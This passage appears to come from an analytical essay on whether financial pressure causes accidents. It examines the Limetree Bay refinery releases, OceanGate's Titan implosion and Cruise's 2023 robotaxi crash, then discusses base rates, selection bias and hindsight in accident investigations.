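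Soon after the restart, a fine spray of oil fell on nearby houses and got into the cisterns where people collect rainwater to drink. More releases of oil and foul-smelling gas followed in April and May 2021, and that May the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the refinery to shut for 60 days. Limetree could not raise the money to reopen it and planned to lay off about 271 workers, S&P Global (2021) reported. The company filed for bankruptcy in July, blaming severe regulatory and financial constraints, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Limetree Bay files Chapter 11* (2021).

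The evidence that financial pressure caused the releases is much weaker than it is for Texas City. The EPA issued its *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) under a power meant for stopping dangerous pollution, and it does not have to explain in such an order why an owner let the pollution happen. Inside Climate News described failures by both equipment and operators, as might be expected at a plant from the 1960s that had stood idle for eight years. There seems to be no public report like the one on Texas City, which included emails about a repair that managers refused to fund.

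The owners may have hurried for another reason, the risk of losing an important permit. They had obtained it in December 2020, in the last weeks of an administration that wanted the refinery to reopen. The next administration withdrew it three months later, as E&E News' *Troubled refinery bankrupt after EPA shutdown* reported. An owner who foresaw the withdrawal would have wanted the refinery running as early as possible, even with no interest to pay.

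The case also only partly fits the theory of risk-shifting. ArcLight had already lost most of what it could lose, but EIG controlled the refinery at the restart and had a lot of new money at risk. The bankruptcy shows more clearly how limited liability works within a group of companies. The refining business went bankrupt while its parent kept running the oil storage terminal next door, BloombergQuint reported. The EPA had addressed its order to both businesses, but people with claims against the refinery could not assume that the terminal would pay them.

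### OceanGate: an untested hull and a shortage of money

Of these cases, OceanGate is the most like a small AI laboratory. It was a private company with a new technology, a confident founder and little supervision. It built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

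Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. The middle of Titan's hull was a cylinder of carbon fibre, a light material that behaves less predictably under great pressure. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its designers had assumed. The company therefore did not know how many dives the hull could survive. It had replaced an earlier hull after finding damage in it in 2019.

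OceanGate relied on sensors in its submersible, Titan, to warn the pilot if the hull was about to fail, but never showed that the warning would come early enough for the pilot to reach the surface. Other sensors recorded strain in the hull for engineers to study after each dive. According to ABC News (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the company had analysed this data badly and missed damage after dive 80. The board found that OceanGate should have stopped using Titan at once, but the company kept using it until it imploded on dive 88.

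The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives the best account of the role money played in the accident. Its summary lists eight primary causes and four contributing ones. One contributing cause is a culture in which leaders put "mounting financial shortfalls", customers' expectations and operational demands ahead of the authority of the person in charge of each dive. One former employee told investigators that the company was "economically very stressed" and made decisions that compromised safety, according to heise online's *Deadly Titanic dive*.

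OceanGate's clearest saving was on storage. It left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland over the winter before the accident, and the U.S. Coast Guard tied that decision to the company's lack of money, according to Courthouse News. Changes in temperature may have weakened the hull. The Coast Guard lists the failure to protect and maintain the hull that winter as one of the accident's eight primary causes, so the official link between money and the accident is fairly firm for storage.

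But dive 80 was in the summer of 2022, so the hull was already damaged before the company saved anything on storage. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought the cylinder had probably weakened a little on every dive, and listed storage as only one of several possible sources of defects, along with manufacturing, operations and transport. Storing the hull in a warm warehouse might have delayed the accident without preventing it. OceanGate had also chosen its design and testing methods years before the shortage of 2023. Money may have influenced those choices too, because thorough tests of a new hull are expensive, but the summary attributes them to bad engineering.

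The summary does not list investor pressure among the causes. Rush dominated the company, and OceanGate discouraged staff from raising safety concerns by firing senior employees or letting others fear they would be fired. Outsiders had few chances to stop him because no country had registered Titan and no independent body had certified it. A former employee complained to the US workplace safety agency in 2018, but the agency did not investigate in time. The U.S. Coast Guard thought that earlier intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic trips.

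OceanGate almost certainly had too few assets to pay the damages from a fatal accident. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a customs declaration valued Titan and its launch platform at about $4.2 million. The family of one victim later sued for more than $50 million. But Rush piloted Titan himself, so he must have believed it was safe enough. Limited liability cannot explain that mistake, and a higher valuation might not have corrected it. With more money, he might have stored Titan properly, or built more submersibles with the same kind of hull.

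### Cruise: the accident came before the fall in value

Cruise developed self-driving taxis in San Francisco. General Motors owned most of the company, and outside shareholders owned the rest. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million at the start and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use.

SoftBank's second payment to Cruise, of $1.35 billion, fell due when Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public in February 2022. SoftBank never paid it, and in March General Motors bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself. Cruise's managers may have hurried to meet the condition for the payment before 2022, but that condition had lapsed well over a year before the accident.

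Cruise still had reasons to expand. In 2021, General Motors told its investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, but Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023. In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected because driverless cars had got in the way of its crews.

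On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging.

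The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated on Cruise's behalf how the company had dealt with officials and the press, and blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. It did not examine how Cruise had set its budget, so its report is weak evidence for or against financial pressure having played a part. No public inquiry has identified a test that Cruise dropped to save money or a launch date that it kept against the advice of its safety staff.

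The financial damage came after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In early 2024 it cut its internal estimate of its share value by more than half, which hurt employees who received shares as pay. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason, but it had set Cruise back a year while its rival Waymo kept growing.

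Yearly figures for 2023 and 2024 would show a serious accident, a large fall in value and deep budget cuts, so a researcher who had only those figures could easily conclude that the falling valuation caused the accident. The dates within those years show that the accident came first. Limetree's bankruptcy also followed its releases, although its owners were already losing money.

Cruise is better evidence for the theory that an accident can destroy a firm's future profits. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, while its owners lost billions when the taxi business ended. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021, but having so much to lose evidently did not make the firm careful enough, perhaps because managers underestimated how severely regulators would react.

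### Accidents that did not happen

These five cases cannot show how often financial pressure leads to an accident, because each one is known for its accident. Investigators rarely visit a firm that cut its safety budget and had no accident. Suppose they study ten disasters and find that eight followed budget cuts. What that means depends on how many firms had cut their budgets without a disaster:

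relative risk = (accidents after cuts ÷ firms that cut) ÷ (other accidents ÷ firms that did not cut)

| Share of all firms that had cut their budgets | Risk at those firms compared with others |
|---|---|
| 80% | The same |
| 50% | 4 times as high |
| 20% | 16 times as high |

Most old refineries and loss-making factories have probably cut a budget at some point, so the 80% row may be closer to the truth than the 20% row. In the 80% row, the cuts had no effect.

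The Texas City report contains some of the missing comparisons. After the explosion, BP found that 17 blowdown systems at its five US refineries handled flammable materials, so the dangerous design was common and had usually caused no disaster. Operators had also filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups in the five years before the explosion. Each time this caused no accident, the practice must have looked safer. Titan's earlier trips to the Titanic and back, in 2021 and 2022, must have made it look safer too.

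Even a cut that greatly raises the risk of disaster will usually not be followed by one. Suppose cutting maintenance doubles a plant's yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If 1,000 plants make the cut, about 990 will have no disaster in the next five years, and their managers will seem to have saved money sensibly. About ten plants will have one. Investigators will find that all ten had cut maintenance, although about five of the disasters would have happened anyway.

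Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether financial pressure caused an accident. A large refinery turns down many safety proposals every year, most of which would not have prevented an accident. After an explosion, investigators look for the one that would have, and the decision to save $150,000 on a pipe then looks like an obvious mistake. Witnesses also give their accounts knowing the outcome. OceanGate's former employee may have been right about the company's finances, but investigators heard from him after five people had died.

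Documents written before an accident are better evidence than later accounts, because their writers did not know it would happen. BP's 2002 study, its 2003 audit and the March 2005 safety plan were all written beforehand, as was the 2018 complaint about OceanGate. This evidence is still incomplete, because safety managers at other plants write similar warnings and no accident follows. A researcher would have to collect those warnings too and count how many of the total preceded a disaster.

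Investigators' findings also depend on what they look for. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board modelled its work on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had examined NASA's culture and organisation as well as the broken part, so the board was likely to ask about budgets. The official order at Limetree Bay dealt with stopping pollution, and Cruise's inquiry dealt with what the company had told regulators. Financial pressure could have mattered more in both cases than the record suggests, but private firms do not have to publish the accounts that would settle the question.

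Comparing sites within one company would avoid some of these problems. BP set the same 25% cost-cutting target for refineries whose managers responded differently, and one manager refused to meet it in full. With records of leaks, overdue repairs and spending at each site before and after 1999, a researcher could test whether the refineries that cut most became more dangerous, even without another explosion.
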